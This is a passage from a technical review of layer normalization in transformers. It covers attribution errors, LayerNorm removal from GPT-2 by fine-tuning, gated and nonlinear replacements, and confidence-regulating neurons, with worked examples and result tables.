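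Replacing a whole stream vector also counts as a large change. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, compared gradient estimates with activation patching on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". In GPT-2 Small, the estimates were good for attention heads and for most layers' outputs, but bad for the residual stream and for the first MLP. Nanda had expected nearly perfect estimates for the stream near the end of the model, where little computation remains. He attributed the failure to normalization.

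For example, normalization produces such an error when we patch the final stream with a replacement that has the same scale and a cosine of 0.5 with the original. Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is −3 with the original stream and 3 with the replacement, so patching changes the difference by 6. The gradient ignores the part of the replacement that lies along the original stream, so it predicts a change of $3 - 0.5 \times (-3) = 4.5$. This is too small because it subtracts only half of the original difference of −3.

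Freezing the scale gives exactly 6 in this example because the two scales are equal. Nanda suggests treating the scale as a constant when taking gradients, as long as the model doesn't use normalization for meaningful computation. This removes only the error caused by normalization, which may not be the main source of error. Gradient estimates for the residual stream were no better in Baroni and colleagues' models without normalization.

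### Why direct logit attribution can be wrong by half

The best-known evidence that normalization matters comes from direct logit attribution. This method estimates how much a component, such as an attention head, directly adds to a token's logit, without counting its influence on later components. It multiplies the component's output by the output matrix and divides by the final normalization scale recorded during the same run.

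Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate with the true direct effect for every head in GPT-2 Small. To get the true effect, they subtracted the head's output from the final stream, normalized again with the new scale, and measured the change in the logit of the correct next token. Over 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens, the average error was 49% of the average true effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. The average error was 58% in a version of the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

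How can a division that is almost linear cause such a large error? The paper doesn't derive the error, but the algebra is short. Let $r$ be the final stream, $c$ the head's output, $W$ the output matrix with the centring and gain folded in, and $\sigma'$ the scale without $c$. The true effect is $rW/\sigma - (r-c)W/\sigma'$ and the estimate is $cW/\sigma$. Subtracting the estimate from the true effect gives

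$$\text{error} = (r - c)\,W\,\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{1}{\sigma'}\Big)$$

The bracket on the right is small when the head barely affects the scale, but it multiplies $(r-c)W$, the contribution of everything in the stream except the head. The error is therefore a small fraction of a large logit, and if the effect being measured is also small, the two may be similar in size.

Suppose removing a head reduces the scale by 1%, and compare the correct token with a competing one. The numbers are invented.

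| | Correct token | Competing token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without the head | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Direct logit attribution | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Error from the change in scale | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| True direct effect | 0.40 | −0.08 | 0.48 |

The error is half the true effect for the correct token's logit alone, but only about 4% for the difference between the two tokens' logits, because most of the error is common to both. Differences between logits determine the model's predictions. A large offset shared by all the logits would increase the error in the raw logits without affecting the error in their differences.

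This explanation is reasoning, not a finding of the paper. It fits Baroni and colleagues' report that the size of the error was not consistently proportional to the size of the head's effect. According to the formula, it shouldn't be, because the error depends on the rest of the stream. Repeating their measurement with logit differences would test the explanation directly.

The cancellation is weaker when the two logits are far apart. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive an equivalent formula and note that if the scale falls by about 2%, a gap of 10 logits grows by 0.2. In many models, a head's direct effect counts as significant when it exceeds 1, so an error of 0.2 isn't negligible.

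Rushing and Nanda found that the final normalization contributes to self-repair, in which removing a head does less damage than its direct effect suggests because other parts of the model compensate. Removing a head tends to reduce the residual stream's norm, so the normalization divides by a smaller scale and amplifies what remains. When they set the output of a helpful last-layer head in Pythia-160M to zero, the correct token's logit sometimes increased, even for heads where only the final normalization could respond to the removal.

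The change in scale depends on what replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda looked at one last-layer head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest. Setting its output to zero reduced the scale on all of these tokens, while substituting its output from unrelated text reduced it on 91%. Removing another head in that layer typically shortened the residual stream vector by around 5%. Baroni and colleagues subtracted each head's output, which is the same as setting it to zero, so their 49% error may be higher than the error from a milder replacement.

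Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over heads and models. They consider this figure rough because the raw percentages were so extreme that they had to limit each one to between 0 and 100%.

It is also debatable whether the frozen estimate or the "true" effect better measures a head's contribution. The true effect measures how the logit would change if the head's output were removed at the end of the model, including the effect of rescaling everything else in the stream. The frozen estimate measures how much of the actual logit came from the head. Frozen estimates add up to the actual logit, apart from constant terms, whereas true effects generally do not, so the frozen estimates are useful for dividing the logit among components.

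In Baroni and colleagues' version of GPT-2 Small without normalization, the error was exactly zero. It must be zero when the scale is constant, because $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are then equal and the bracket in the formula is zero.

### Networks that compute with normalization alone

Normalization can implement complex nonlinear functions, as in the toy models by Winsor (2022) that Baroni and colleagues cite. Winsor's networks alternated affine maps with division of each vector by its length, and had no other activation function. One network with three-entry hidden vectors learned to separate two interleaved spirals. A deeper one learned to classify points on a sphere divided into eight regions, with neighbouring regions in opposite classes.

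Stretching and shifting the data before normalizing explain much of how these networks work. Stretching the data along one axis pushes points towards the two ends of that axis, which roughly separates positive from negative values. Shifting the data can fold it, so that points from opposite ends land close together. A network could use folding to separate very hot and very cold temperatures from moderate ones.

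The simplest example is the vector $(a, 1)$, where $a$ is the input and 1 is a constant. Dividing the vector by its length changes the second entry to $1/\sqrt{a^2+1}$, which is 1 at $a = 0$ and 0.32 at both $a = 3$ and $a = -3$. The network has computed something like the absolute value of $a$, as the toy MLP did with two ReLUs.

The effect is strong here because $a$ makes up most of the vector. With 766 more entries, each of size 1, the normalized constant falls by only 0.6% when $a$ goes from 0 to 3, compared with 68% before. A trained language model could still use this effect by amplifying tiny differences or by putting very large values in a few entries. The toy networks show that normalization can do such computation, but they are weak evidence that it does so in a wide stream where many features share the same scale.

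### Circuit collapse

A shared scale could also cause interference between features. Menary and colleagues consider a head that needs only one kind of information, such as a token's position. Before normalization, a matrix can extract the position and ignore everything else. After normalization, the extracted vector is

$$\frac{x_{\text{pos}}}{\lVert x_{\text{pos}} + x_{\text{type}} + x_{\text{prev}} \rVert}$$

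where the other two terms hold the token's identity and the previous token's identity. A change in either of these can strengthen or weaken the position signal. Menary and colleagues show that a model avoids this only if each kind of information has a constant length and is perpendicular to all the others.

This interference affects queries and keys differently. The scale at the query's position multiplies all of that query's scores by the same factor, so it can make the attention pattern sharper or flatter but can't change which position scores highest. Each key has its own scale, so changes in those scales can reorder the scores. If a head gives two positions scores of 30 and 26, the first gets a weight of 0.98. If the first key then shrinks by 8% and the second grows by 8%, the scores become 27.6 and 28.1, and the first position's weight drops to 0.38. Menary and colleagues call such a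 switch from one token to another "circuit collapse".

They tested for collapse in their addition model by adding random noise to the lengths of the query, key and value vectors, one layer at a time. With noise of 11%, collapse occurred in 1% of the cases where a head had put at least 95% of its attention on one token. Two other versions of the model reached the same rate at noise of 7.5% and 5.5%. A vector a tenth as long as the stream typically changes the scale by only 0.5–0.9%, which is much less than sharply focused heads can tolerate.

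Errors that look harmless in one normalization can add up across a model. When Menary and colleagues applied 1% noise in all layers at once, the model's accuracy fell by about 10%. Most of this drop seems to have come from heads that spread their attention more widely, because adding small amounts of noise only to the queries and keys of sharply focused heads had little effect.

But this noise perturbed the query, key and value independently, whereas in a trained model all three come from the same normalized vector at each position, so a change in its scale multiplies them by the same factor. A trained model may also have adapted to the scales it normally encounters. The addition model still predicted 91% of tokens correctly, even though its vectors varied in length by up to 20% in most cases. Menary and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated the interference and did not observe it directly,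 and that larger models trained on other data may respond differently.

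## Removing normalization from trained models by fine-tuning

If a token's normalization scale varies little, a constant should be able to replace it, and the rest of the normalization could then be folded into the neighbouring weights. Replacing the scale everywhere at once breaks a trained GPT-2, but replacing it gradually, with some training between steps, usually raises perplexity by only a few percent.

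### The first removal, in GPT-2 Small

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) found that replacing every LayerNorm scale at once raised the loss far above 20 or made it undefined, and further training could not repair the model. For comparison, a model that gives all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability has a loss of 10.8.

A gradual schedule worked, with two precautions. One normalization serves the queries, keys and values of an attention layer. Heimersheim split it so that the queries and keys could lose their normalization first, because the values seemed more sensitive. The first token of a text and the end-of-text tokens, whose vectors are unusually long, had their own constant until late in the run. One of the runs went as follows:

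1. At step 50, replace the scale in all twelve MLP normalizations.
2. From step 100 to step 320, replace it for queries and keys, one block every 20 steps.
3. At step 350, replace it for the values in all twelve blocks.
4. At step 400, replace it in the final normalization.
5. Drop the separate constant for end-of-text tokens at step 500 and the one for first tokens at step 700.
6. Keep training until step 1,000.

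Each step used about half a million tokens of OpenWebText, an open re-creation of GPT-2's training data. A run of this length took about two hours on one GPU. The loss on OpenWebText ended at 3.014, which is lower than the original model's 3.095, but the original had no extra training. A control that kept its normalization and trained for the same number of steps reached 2.989. Removing normalization therefore raised the loss by 0.025, which is a 2.5% increase in perplexity. In the run with the lowest loss, the model without normalization reached 3.000 and the control reached 2.966.

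Another run replaced the scale for the MLPs, queries, keys and values of all twelve blocks at step 50, but kept the separate constants until step 200 and the final normalization until step 300. This did not ruin the model, although its validation loss never fell below 3.1. So the final normalization and the few tokens with very long vectors may be much of the reason why replacing everything at once ruins it. At the other extreme, a run that made every replacement at a different step avoided large spikes in the loss but ended at 3.006, slightly worse than the best run.

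On the Pile, a collection of more varied text, removing normalization raised the loss by about 0.05. Heimersheim estimated from published scaling laws that this is like shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters, and would not expect anyone to accept that in a commercial model. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, was 29.5% without normalization and 30.0% for the control, but guessing scores 25%, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of removal.

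### Scaling up to GPT-2 XL

Baroni and colleagues, a group that includes Heimersheim, extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They also replace the scale $\sigma$ with a constant $\bar\sigma$, so that normalization becomes

$$\frac{Px}{\bar\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $P$ subtracts the mean as before, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned gain and shift. This is affine in $x$.

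After a short period of ordinary fine-tuning, the procedure removes the normalizations in a fixed order. It starts with the MLP normalizations, from the first block to the last, then removes the query-key normalizations, then the value normalizations, each in the same block order. It removes the final normalization last. GPT-2 Small has 37 removals between steps 20 and 104, two or three steps apart, and training continues to step 300. GPT-2 XL has 145 removals between steps 50 and 722, and the published version comes from step 800.

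The original method computed each constant in advance. This worked for Small and Medium, but Baroni and colleagues report that gradients exploded in Large and XL. Fine-tuning changes the scales, so a constant computed at the start of the run may no longer match by the time the normalization is removed. They now measure the average scale during training and freeze it when they remove the normalization. For Large and XL, they also average over recent batches, because a single small batch can be unrepresentative.

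They also found a bug in the original method's treatment of first tokens. Fixing it made removal smoother, but dropping the separate constant at the end of a run then almost always caused a spike from which the model didn't recover. The published procedure uses one constant for all tokens and instead trains the model to make their scales more alike, by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma - \hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

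Here $\sigma$ is a token's scale at the final normalization and $\hat\sigma$ is the average scale over ordinary tokens. First tokens and end-of-text tokens do not count towards $\hat\sigma$, but the penalty still applies to them. The penalty squares the deviations, so tokens with extreme scales contribute the most.

Removing the MLP normalizations caused the largest spikes in the loss. These were removed first, so some of the damage may have occurred because the model hadn't adapted yet. Removing the query-key and value normalizations caused only small spikes, but gradients exploded most often while the value normalizations were being removed. In some runs, the researchers could remove the MLP or query-key normalizations from all blocks at once, but removing the value normalizations always required gaps between blocks.

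A likely reason is that nothing limits an oversized value. If a token's scale is ten times the constant, its value vector is ten times too long, and every head that attends to the token writes that vector into the residual stream. An oversized key can redirect attention, but the attention weights still sum to one. This would also explain how Heimersheim could remove all twelve value normalizations in one step while the longest vectors still had their own constant.

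### What removal costs

The controls in this experiment are copies of GPT-2 that kept their normalization and trained for the same number of steps at the same learning rates. The table gives the losses.

| Model | OpenWebText: original | Control | No normalization | Filtered Pile: original | Control | No normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
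| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

All four models without normalization beat the original GPT-2 on OpenWebText, but this only shows that fine-tuning on OpenWebText improves performance on that dataset. Compared with the controls, removing normalization raised the loss by 0.014 to 0.067, equivalent to a 1.4% to 6.9% increase in perplexity.

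On the filtered Pile, by contrast, comparing with the original makes removing normalization look worse than it is. Baroni and colleagues report the gap to the best model in each group. This gap is 0.081 for GPT-2 Large, but the control is 0.073 worse than the original, so less than 0.009 of the gap comes from the removal itself.

The filtering favours the models without normalization. It excludes any text containing tokens that OpenWebText lacks, such as tabs and certain control characters, which probably removes a lot of source code. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 Large has a loss of 2.750 without normalization, compared with 2.623 for the control. This gap of 0.127 is about fifteen times the gap on filtered text. Removing normalization seems to hurt performance more on text unlike the fine-tuning data.

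The gap to the controls stayed roughly constant with longer fine-tuning, although Baroni and colleagues had expected it to close. They suggest that normalization provides a small benefit that more training can't replace. The procedure may be partly responsible, though. Heimersheim's slower schedules raised GPT-2 Small's loss on OpenWebText by only 0.025 to 0.040, compared with 0.067 in Baroni and colleagues' study, and the original model's loss is almost the same in both. The controls also trained without the penalty on uneven scales, so the gap includes any harm from that penalty.

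The fine-tuning requires between 0.3% and 1% as much data as the original training. GPT-2 XL has twelve times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but needed only 2.6 times as many tokens. Baroni and colleagues conclude that data needs grow more slowly than model size, but caution that they have too few results for a reliable scaling law. Computing time grew faster, from 1.5 GPU-hours for Small to 26 for XL. The team also had to tune the learning rate and batch size, and sometimes restart from saved checkpoints after a failure.

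### Three texts that break the largest model

On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without normalization has a mean loss of 130.2, compared with 2.47 for the control. Its median loss per token is 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, and 95% of its losses fall in nearly the same range as the original's.

Three of the 10,000 test sequences account for the difference. One contains a court opinion and the other two contain source code. The failures start where a line break is followed by a character that rarely or never follows one in OpenWebText. The loss on that character is 54 for a form feed, 51 for a tab and 399 for a second line break. The model recovers for a while after the form feed and the tab, then fails completely later in the sequence. It doesn't recover after the second line break. Losses on single tokens reach five million. The three sequences must have an average loss of about 400,000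 per token to raise the average over all 10.2 million tokens to 130.

The original model can't fail this badly because its final normalization gives every vector the same length before the gain and shift, which limits the logits and therefore the loss. With a constant scale instead, a vector 100,000 times too long produces logits about 100,000 times too large. Attention heads can also carry such a vector to later positions through their value paths, with no normalization to bring it back to an ordinary length. This may be how the failure spreads through the rest of the text.

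These failures are too rare to noticeably affect the median, and filtering removes them from the test. They suggest that normalization helps partly by limiting the damage from unusual inputs, a benefit that an average over ordinary text barely measures.

### Did the original model use its normalization?

Baroni and colleagues' July 2025 preprint, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The version listed for ICLR 2026, titled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, concludes only that LayerNorm is "not essential at inference to maintain comparable performance in these models".

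The experiments support only the narrower claim. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a good loss afterwards shows that a similar model can work without normalization, not that the original model didn't use it. Suppose a model computes an absolute value through normalization, as in the toy example with the vector $(a, 1)$. After removal, fine-tuning could train an MLP to compute the same thing with two ReLUs. The loss would recover even though the original model had used normalization to compute the absolute value.

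Heimersheim reports that GPT-2 does not work with constant normalization scales until it has been fine-tuned, so the original model depends on its normalization. But it may only need normalization to keep a few very long vectors in range. Neurons in the last MLP that adjust how confident GPT-2's predictions are give better evidence that the model uses normalization, because they act through the final normalization and stop having an effect once it is removed.

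Heimersheim also takes the successful removal as evidence that interpretability researchers can safely treat normalization as linear, but this inference is weaker than it looks. Researchers who freeze normalization usually record each token's own scale, which reproduces the original output exactly, whereas removal gives all tokens the same scale. The failure of constant scales in the original model therefore isn't evidence against freezing, and the success of a model with different weights doesn't show how large the errors from freezing are in the original.

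### One gate for all layers

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, remove normalization from all layers together but do it slowly. Their replacement, TaperNorm, mixes normalization with a fixed rescaling:

$$\mathrm{TaperNorm}(h) = g\,\frac{h}{r(h)} \odot \gamma + (1-g)\,c\,h \odot \tilde\gamma$$

Here $h$ is a token's vector, $r(h)$ is its root mean square, $\gamma$ is the usual gain and $\tilde\gamma$ is a second gain that starts as a copy of the first. The gate $g$ starts at 1, which gives ordinary RMSNorm, and falls smoothly to 0, which leaves a linear map. All the normalizations share the same gate. (The version for LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and adds the shift.)

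For a token with $r(h) = 1.2$ in a layer where $c = 1$, normalization multiplies the vector by 0.83, ignoring the gains. The factor is 0.92 at $g = 0.5$ and 1 at $g = 0$. The one-at-a-time procedure changes the factor from 0.83 to 1 in a single step, but in only one place at a time.

Each layer's constant $c$ minimizes the squared difference between the normalized and the rescaled vectors just before the gate starts to fall. If all gains are equal, this means minimizing the average of $(1 - c\,r)^2$, so

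$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}$$

The square gives long vectors a lot of influence. If one token in 1,024 has a scale of 10 and the rest have a scale of 1, then $c$ is 0.92. Dividing by the average scale, as Baroni and colleagues do, would give a factor of 0.99. $\tilde\gamma$ keeps training, so it can make up for a constant that is too small.

Kanavalau and colleagues trained small eight-layer models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The models use RMSNorm and SwiGLU, as many current models do. The gate stayed at 1 for the first 5% of training and then began to fall. One version kept the final normalization, and the other removed it along with the rest. Both versions had a penalty that held the final vectors near a fixed scale, because the logits grew rapidly when a model had neither the penalty nor the final normalization.

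| Parameters | With normalization | Only the final one kept | None kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.154 | 2.185 | 2.193 |
| 3 million | 1.756 | 1.783 | 1.787 |
| 9 million | 1.462 | 1.484 | 1.484 |
| 30 million | 1.277 | 1.286 | 1.287 |

These are averages over six runs, except that the figure for the 9-million-parameter model with no normalization leaves out one run with an unusually high loss. With only the final normalization kept, the loss was 0.7–1.5% higher than with full normalization, and perplexity was 0.9–3.2% higher. The gap shrinks as the models grow, but even the largest model is tiny.

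Even models that adapt during most of their training therefore end up slightly worse, which fits Baroni and colleagues' suggestion that normalization has a real benefit. This isn't conclusive, because the difference appeared mainly near the end of training, when the gate had reached zero and the models had little time to adjust.

Kanavalau and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 with their method and compared the results with Baroni and colleagues' published models. The table shows how much higher each model's loss is than the control's.

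| Model and test text | One at a time | Gate, final one kept | Gate, none kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, OpenWebText | +0.067 | +0.046 | +0.056 |
| Medium, OpenWebText | +0.025 | +0.016 | +0.033 |
| Large, OpenWebText | +0.014 | +0.004 | −0.001 |
| XL, OpenWebText | +0.025 | +0.035 | +0.051 |
| Small, Pile | +0.034 | −0.013 | −0.019 |
| Medium, Pile | +0.083 | +0.019 | +0.050 |
| Large, Pile | +0.127 | +0.163 | +0.031 |
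| XL, Pile | +127.8 | +0.063 | +0.183 |

Neither method is better in every case. On OpenWebText, the gate does better for Small and Large and worse for XL. For Medium, it does better only if the final normalization stays. The models in the middle column also have an advantage because they still have one working normalization.

The last row shows that GPT-2 XL can lose every normalization without its loss on the Pile exploding, so removal doesn't inevitably produce the three broken texts. The different penalty could explain this, since it holds the final vectors to a fixed scale rather than to the current batch's average. But without any normalization, XL's loss is still 0.18 higher than the control's on the Pile, compared with 0.018 higher on the filtered version, so unusual text remains a weakness.

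The practical gain is modest. In the 30-million-parameter model, removing all but the final normalization and folding what was left into the neighbouring weights made text generation 15–18% faster.

### Replacements that stay nonlinear

Researchers can also drop the per-token scale without making the model more linear. Zhu and colleagues' Dynamic Tanh, for example, is $\tanh(\alpha x)$ with a learned $\alpha$. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues searched for a better function of this kind and found Derf, $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x + s)$, where $s$ is a learned shift and erf is the error function, another S-shaped curve. They report that Derf outperforms both LayerNorm and Dynamic Tanh at classifying images, generating images and modelling DNA.

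To see how these functions differ from normalization and from a constant scale, suppose the second entry of the vector $(0.5, 3)$ doubles, giving $(0.5, 6)$.

| Operation | Output for (0.5, 3) | Output for (0.5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | (0.23, 1.39) | (0.12, 1.41) |
| $\tanh(x/2)$ | (0.24, 0.91) | (0.24, 1.00) |
| Division by 2.15 | (0.23, 1.39) | (0.23, 2.79) |

Under RMSNorm, the first output entry halves even though the first input entry didn't change. Dynamic Tanh removes this dependence between entries but still caps the second one. A constant scale also keeps the entries independent, and it is the only one of the three that doesn't limit how large an output entry can get. It is also the only linear one, so it is the only one that can be folded into the next matrix.

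Chen and colleagues attribute Dynamic Tanh's stable training to its constraint on extreme values. The GPT-2 removals show that a trained language model can lose this constraint with little drop in performance on ordinary text. Dynamic Tanh and Derf replace normalization from the start of training, whereas fine-tuned removal starts with a model that normalization has already helped train.

### Models newer than GPT-2

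*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removes normalization from a model of GPT-2's size and makes two other changes. The model's attention uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can set weights to exactly zero, and its MLPs use LeakyReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs where ReLU has a slope of zero. Both functions are piecewise linear, so without normalization the whole model is piecewise polynomial, like the ReLU transformers that Lai and colleagues analyzed. This helps with the paper's goal of checking explanations of the model by computer.

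The fine-tuning ran for 5,000 steps and 1.3 billion tokens, and all 25 normalizations were gone by step 3,400. The final loss on OpenWebText was 3.206, only 0.009 higher than before removal. The comparison has no control model given the same fine-tuning with normalization kept, so removal probably increased the loss by more than that. In Heimersheim's experiment, ordinary fine-tuning alone lowered GPT-2 Small's loss by about 0.1. Perplexity on WikiText-103 improved from 57.2 to 52.5 after removal, but the paper notes that this may also be due to the extra training.

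In *DaMN*, Ryabykin, Zhelavskaya and colleagues (2026) delete or move normalization layers in vision transformers such as ViT-B and Swin-B to save time and energy.

The fine-tuning evidence for language models still comes mostly from the GPT-2 family, which dates from 2019 and whose largest member has 1.5 billion parameters. Baroni and colleagues expect that supporting other families will be fairly straightforward. They began adapting the procedure to Pythia but ran out of time, and their ICLR slides still list as an open question whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Kanavalau and colleagues identify one possible obstacle in modern language models, extreme activations, which none of their experiments tested. A constant scale passes such activations on at full size, so removal may be harder in current models than the GPT-2 results suggest.

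## What changes in a model when normalization is gone

GPT-2 has nearly the same loss without normalization, but it lacks one mechanism for adjusting how confident its predictions are, and its first token no longer has an unusually long vector. Some of the other differences may come from the fine-tuning or from the penalty on uneven scales.

### Neurons that act through the normalization scale

A few neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 have large output weights but barely favour any token over another. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these neurons, which it calls entropy neurons, can still affect the output. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on any logit, and entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. This makes the final vector longer, so the final normalization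 divides by a larger scale and all the logits shrink together.

Suppose the normalization scale is 4 and the logits of three tokens are 5, 3 and 0. A confidence neuron then adds a vector that is perpendicular to the residual stream and three quarters as long. The scale rises to $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$. The new vector adds nothing to the logits directly, so the larger scale multiplies each logit by 4/5, giving 4, 2.4 and 0.

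| Token | Logit at scale 4 | Probability | Logit at scale 5 | Probability | Change in loss if this token is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 87.6% | 4 | 82.0% | +0.07 |
| B | 3 | 11.8% | 2.4 | 16.5% | −0.33 |
| C | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | 1.5% | −0.93 |

The ranking stays the same, but the probabilities are flatter. This increases the loss slightly when the top-ranked option is correct and reduces it a lot when it isn't. If only A and C could be correct, the flatter probabilities would reduce the average loss whenever C was correct more than about 7% of the time.

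Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern in one of GPT-2 Small's strongest confidence neurons. It slightly raised the loss on correct predictions and prevented spikes when the model was confidently wrong, for example when it expected "otherapy" after "Mes". The neuron also responds to repetition. When the researchers repeated a passage of 100 tokens, the model became much more confident the second time, because induction heads could copy from the first. Capping the neuron at its average activation from the first pass reduced the entropy of the predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) by up to 70%, which means the model became even more confident. Forcing an induction head to attend only to the first token substantially lowered the neuron's activation, so the induction head helps drive it.

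To test whether these neurons act through normalization, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss twice, once with the final scale recomputed and once with it frozen. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed substantially for six confidence neurons, and in some cases freezing the scale removed most of the effect. Freezing the scale is therefore a good approximation for most neurons in that layer, but a bad one for the few that act mainly by changing the scale.

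The same study found confidence neurons in several other models, including Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. But large output weights don't reliably identify these neurons. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that in Llama-3-8B, they have smaller output weights than other neurons.

### Confidence after removal

Baroni and colleagues found that the same three confidence neurons were strongest in the original GPT-2 Medium, the fine-tuned control and the version without normalization. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average over 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile. In the original, doing this to all three neurons lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The effect was weaker in the control and absent in the model without normalization.

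The lack of effect follows almost directly from the algebra. With a constant scale, a vector that the output matrix maps to zero can't change the logits, whatever its length. The experiment also shows that fine-tuning did not redirect these neurons. They still have large weights and write mostly into the same kind of direction, where their output no longer has any effect.

The model without normalization is also more confident overall. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, nearly doubled from about 0.019 to 0.034. The July 2025 preprint prints the 0.019 as 0.0019, but the confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 suggests an extra zero.

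Losing three neurons probably explains only part of the 0.33 drop in entropy. Disabling them in the original model lowers entropy by roughly 0.09, about a quarter of that. Other confidence neurons and fine-tuning may each account for some of the rest.

When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three confidence neurons in the fine-tuned GPT-2 Small control, its entropy matched that of the model without normalization, at about 2.785. The losses still differed by about 0.06, so disabling the neurons can reproduce the change in entropy but not the whole change in performance. If two models are equally confident, the one that makes worse predictions is more overconfident, so a fall in entropy alone is not enough to diagnose overconfidence.

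In GPT-2 XL, removing normalization has a much smaller effect on confidence. The first, second and last columns of figures below are from Baroni and colleagues, measured on the filtered Pile.

| Version of GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Loss minus entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.146 | 0.022 |
| Control | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.182 | 0.022 |
| No normalization | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.187 | 0.025 |

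If a model's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, its average loss would equal its average entropy, so a loss higher than the entropy suggests overconfidence. The gap is 0.041 larger without normalization than in the original model, but 0.036 of that increase also appears in the fine-tuned control. By this measure, most of the added overconfidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because the models were trained on OpenWebText and tested on other text. The small increase in calibration error, however, seems to come from removing normalization. The model without normalization also has higher entropy than the control, so removal did not make GPT-2 XL's predictions more sharply peaked than fine-tuning alone did.

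Baroni and colleagues write that all their models without normalization are significantly overconfident compared with their normalized counterparts. The evidence is much stronger in GPT-2 Medium than in GPT-2 XL, possibly because XL relied less on confidence neurons in the first place. In Baroni and colleagues' tests, these neurons affected the loss less in larger models, and disabling the top three in XL shifted its confidence in the opposite direction from the shift in the smaller models.

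Fine-tuning weakens confidence neurons even when normalization stays. The output matrix ignores slightly fewer directions in the fine-tuned versions of Small and Medium, which may be part of the reason, but Baroni and colleagues say they don't have a good explanation.

### The final normalization as an anchor

Confidence neurons adjust the logits from token to token. The final normalization also affects how large the logits become during training. Kanavalau and colleagues describe it as an anchor for the output scale and prove three propositions about it.

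The first concerns a model that still has its final normalization. Let $h$ be the vector that enters it and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. Because normalization cancels any change in the length of $h$, the gradient of the loss has no component along $h$:

$$h \cdot \nabla_h \mathcal{L} = 0$$

Training can still make the model more confident by changing the direction of $h$ or by enlarging the gain and the output matrix, but not by lengthening $h$.

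Without the final normalization, the logits $z$ grow in proportion to $h$. For cross-entropy loss with correct token $y$ and predicted probabilities $p_j$, the second proposition gives

$$h \cdot \nabla_h \mathcal{L} = \sum_j p_j z_j - z_y \;\le\; -(1 - p_y)\,m$$

where $m > 0$ is the correct token's lead over its closest competitor. The middle expression is the average logit, weighted by probability, minus the correct token's logit. If the correct token has the highest logit, this is negative, so lengthening $h$ lowers the loss. Kanavalau and colleagues call the resulting growth "logit chasing".

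With the logits of 5, 3 and 0 from the earlier example, the average logit is 4.73. If A is correct, the expression equals −0.27, so making the vector 1% longer lowers the loss by about 0.003. The proposition covers only this case. If C is correct, the expression equals +4.73, and the same change raises the loss by about 0.047.

The proposition doesn't prove that logits grow without limit over a whole dataset, because a language model inevitably gets many tokens wrong, and those errors push the scale down. Increasing the scale stops lowering the loss once the average upward push from correct predictions equals the average downward push from wrong ones. The TinyStories models provide better evidence of logit growth. Without a final normalization or a penalty, their logits grew rapidly, and adding the penalty strongly suppressed that growth.

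The penalty is $\lambda(r - s)^2$, where $r$ is the root mean square of the vector $h$, $s$ is a fixed target and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Kanavalau and colleagues take $s$ from a running average of the scale just before they begin removing normalization. Their third proposition gives the penalty's gradient along $h$, which is $2\lambda r(r - s)$ if we again ignore the tiny constant. Training therefore shortens the vector when $r$ is above the target, where the gradient is positive, and lengthens it when $r$ is below the target, where the gradient is negative.

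The penalty also affected the gradients inside the blocks. Without it, gradient size depended mainly on whether a model had a final normalization, but adding the penalty largely removed that difference. An explicit penalty can therefore serve part of the function of the final normalization during training, at least in these small models.

The penalty in Baroni and colleagues' procedure constrains scale less than a fixed target would, because its target is the current average scale. If every token has a scale of 4 and all of them rise to 8, that penalty stays at zero, while a penalty with a fixed target of 4 rises to $16\lambda$. Logit growth could therefore have contributed to their models' overconfidence. GPT-2 XL's entropy changed only slightly, which suggests that any such growth had little effect in that model.

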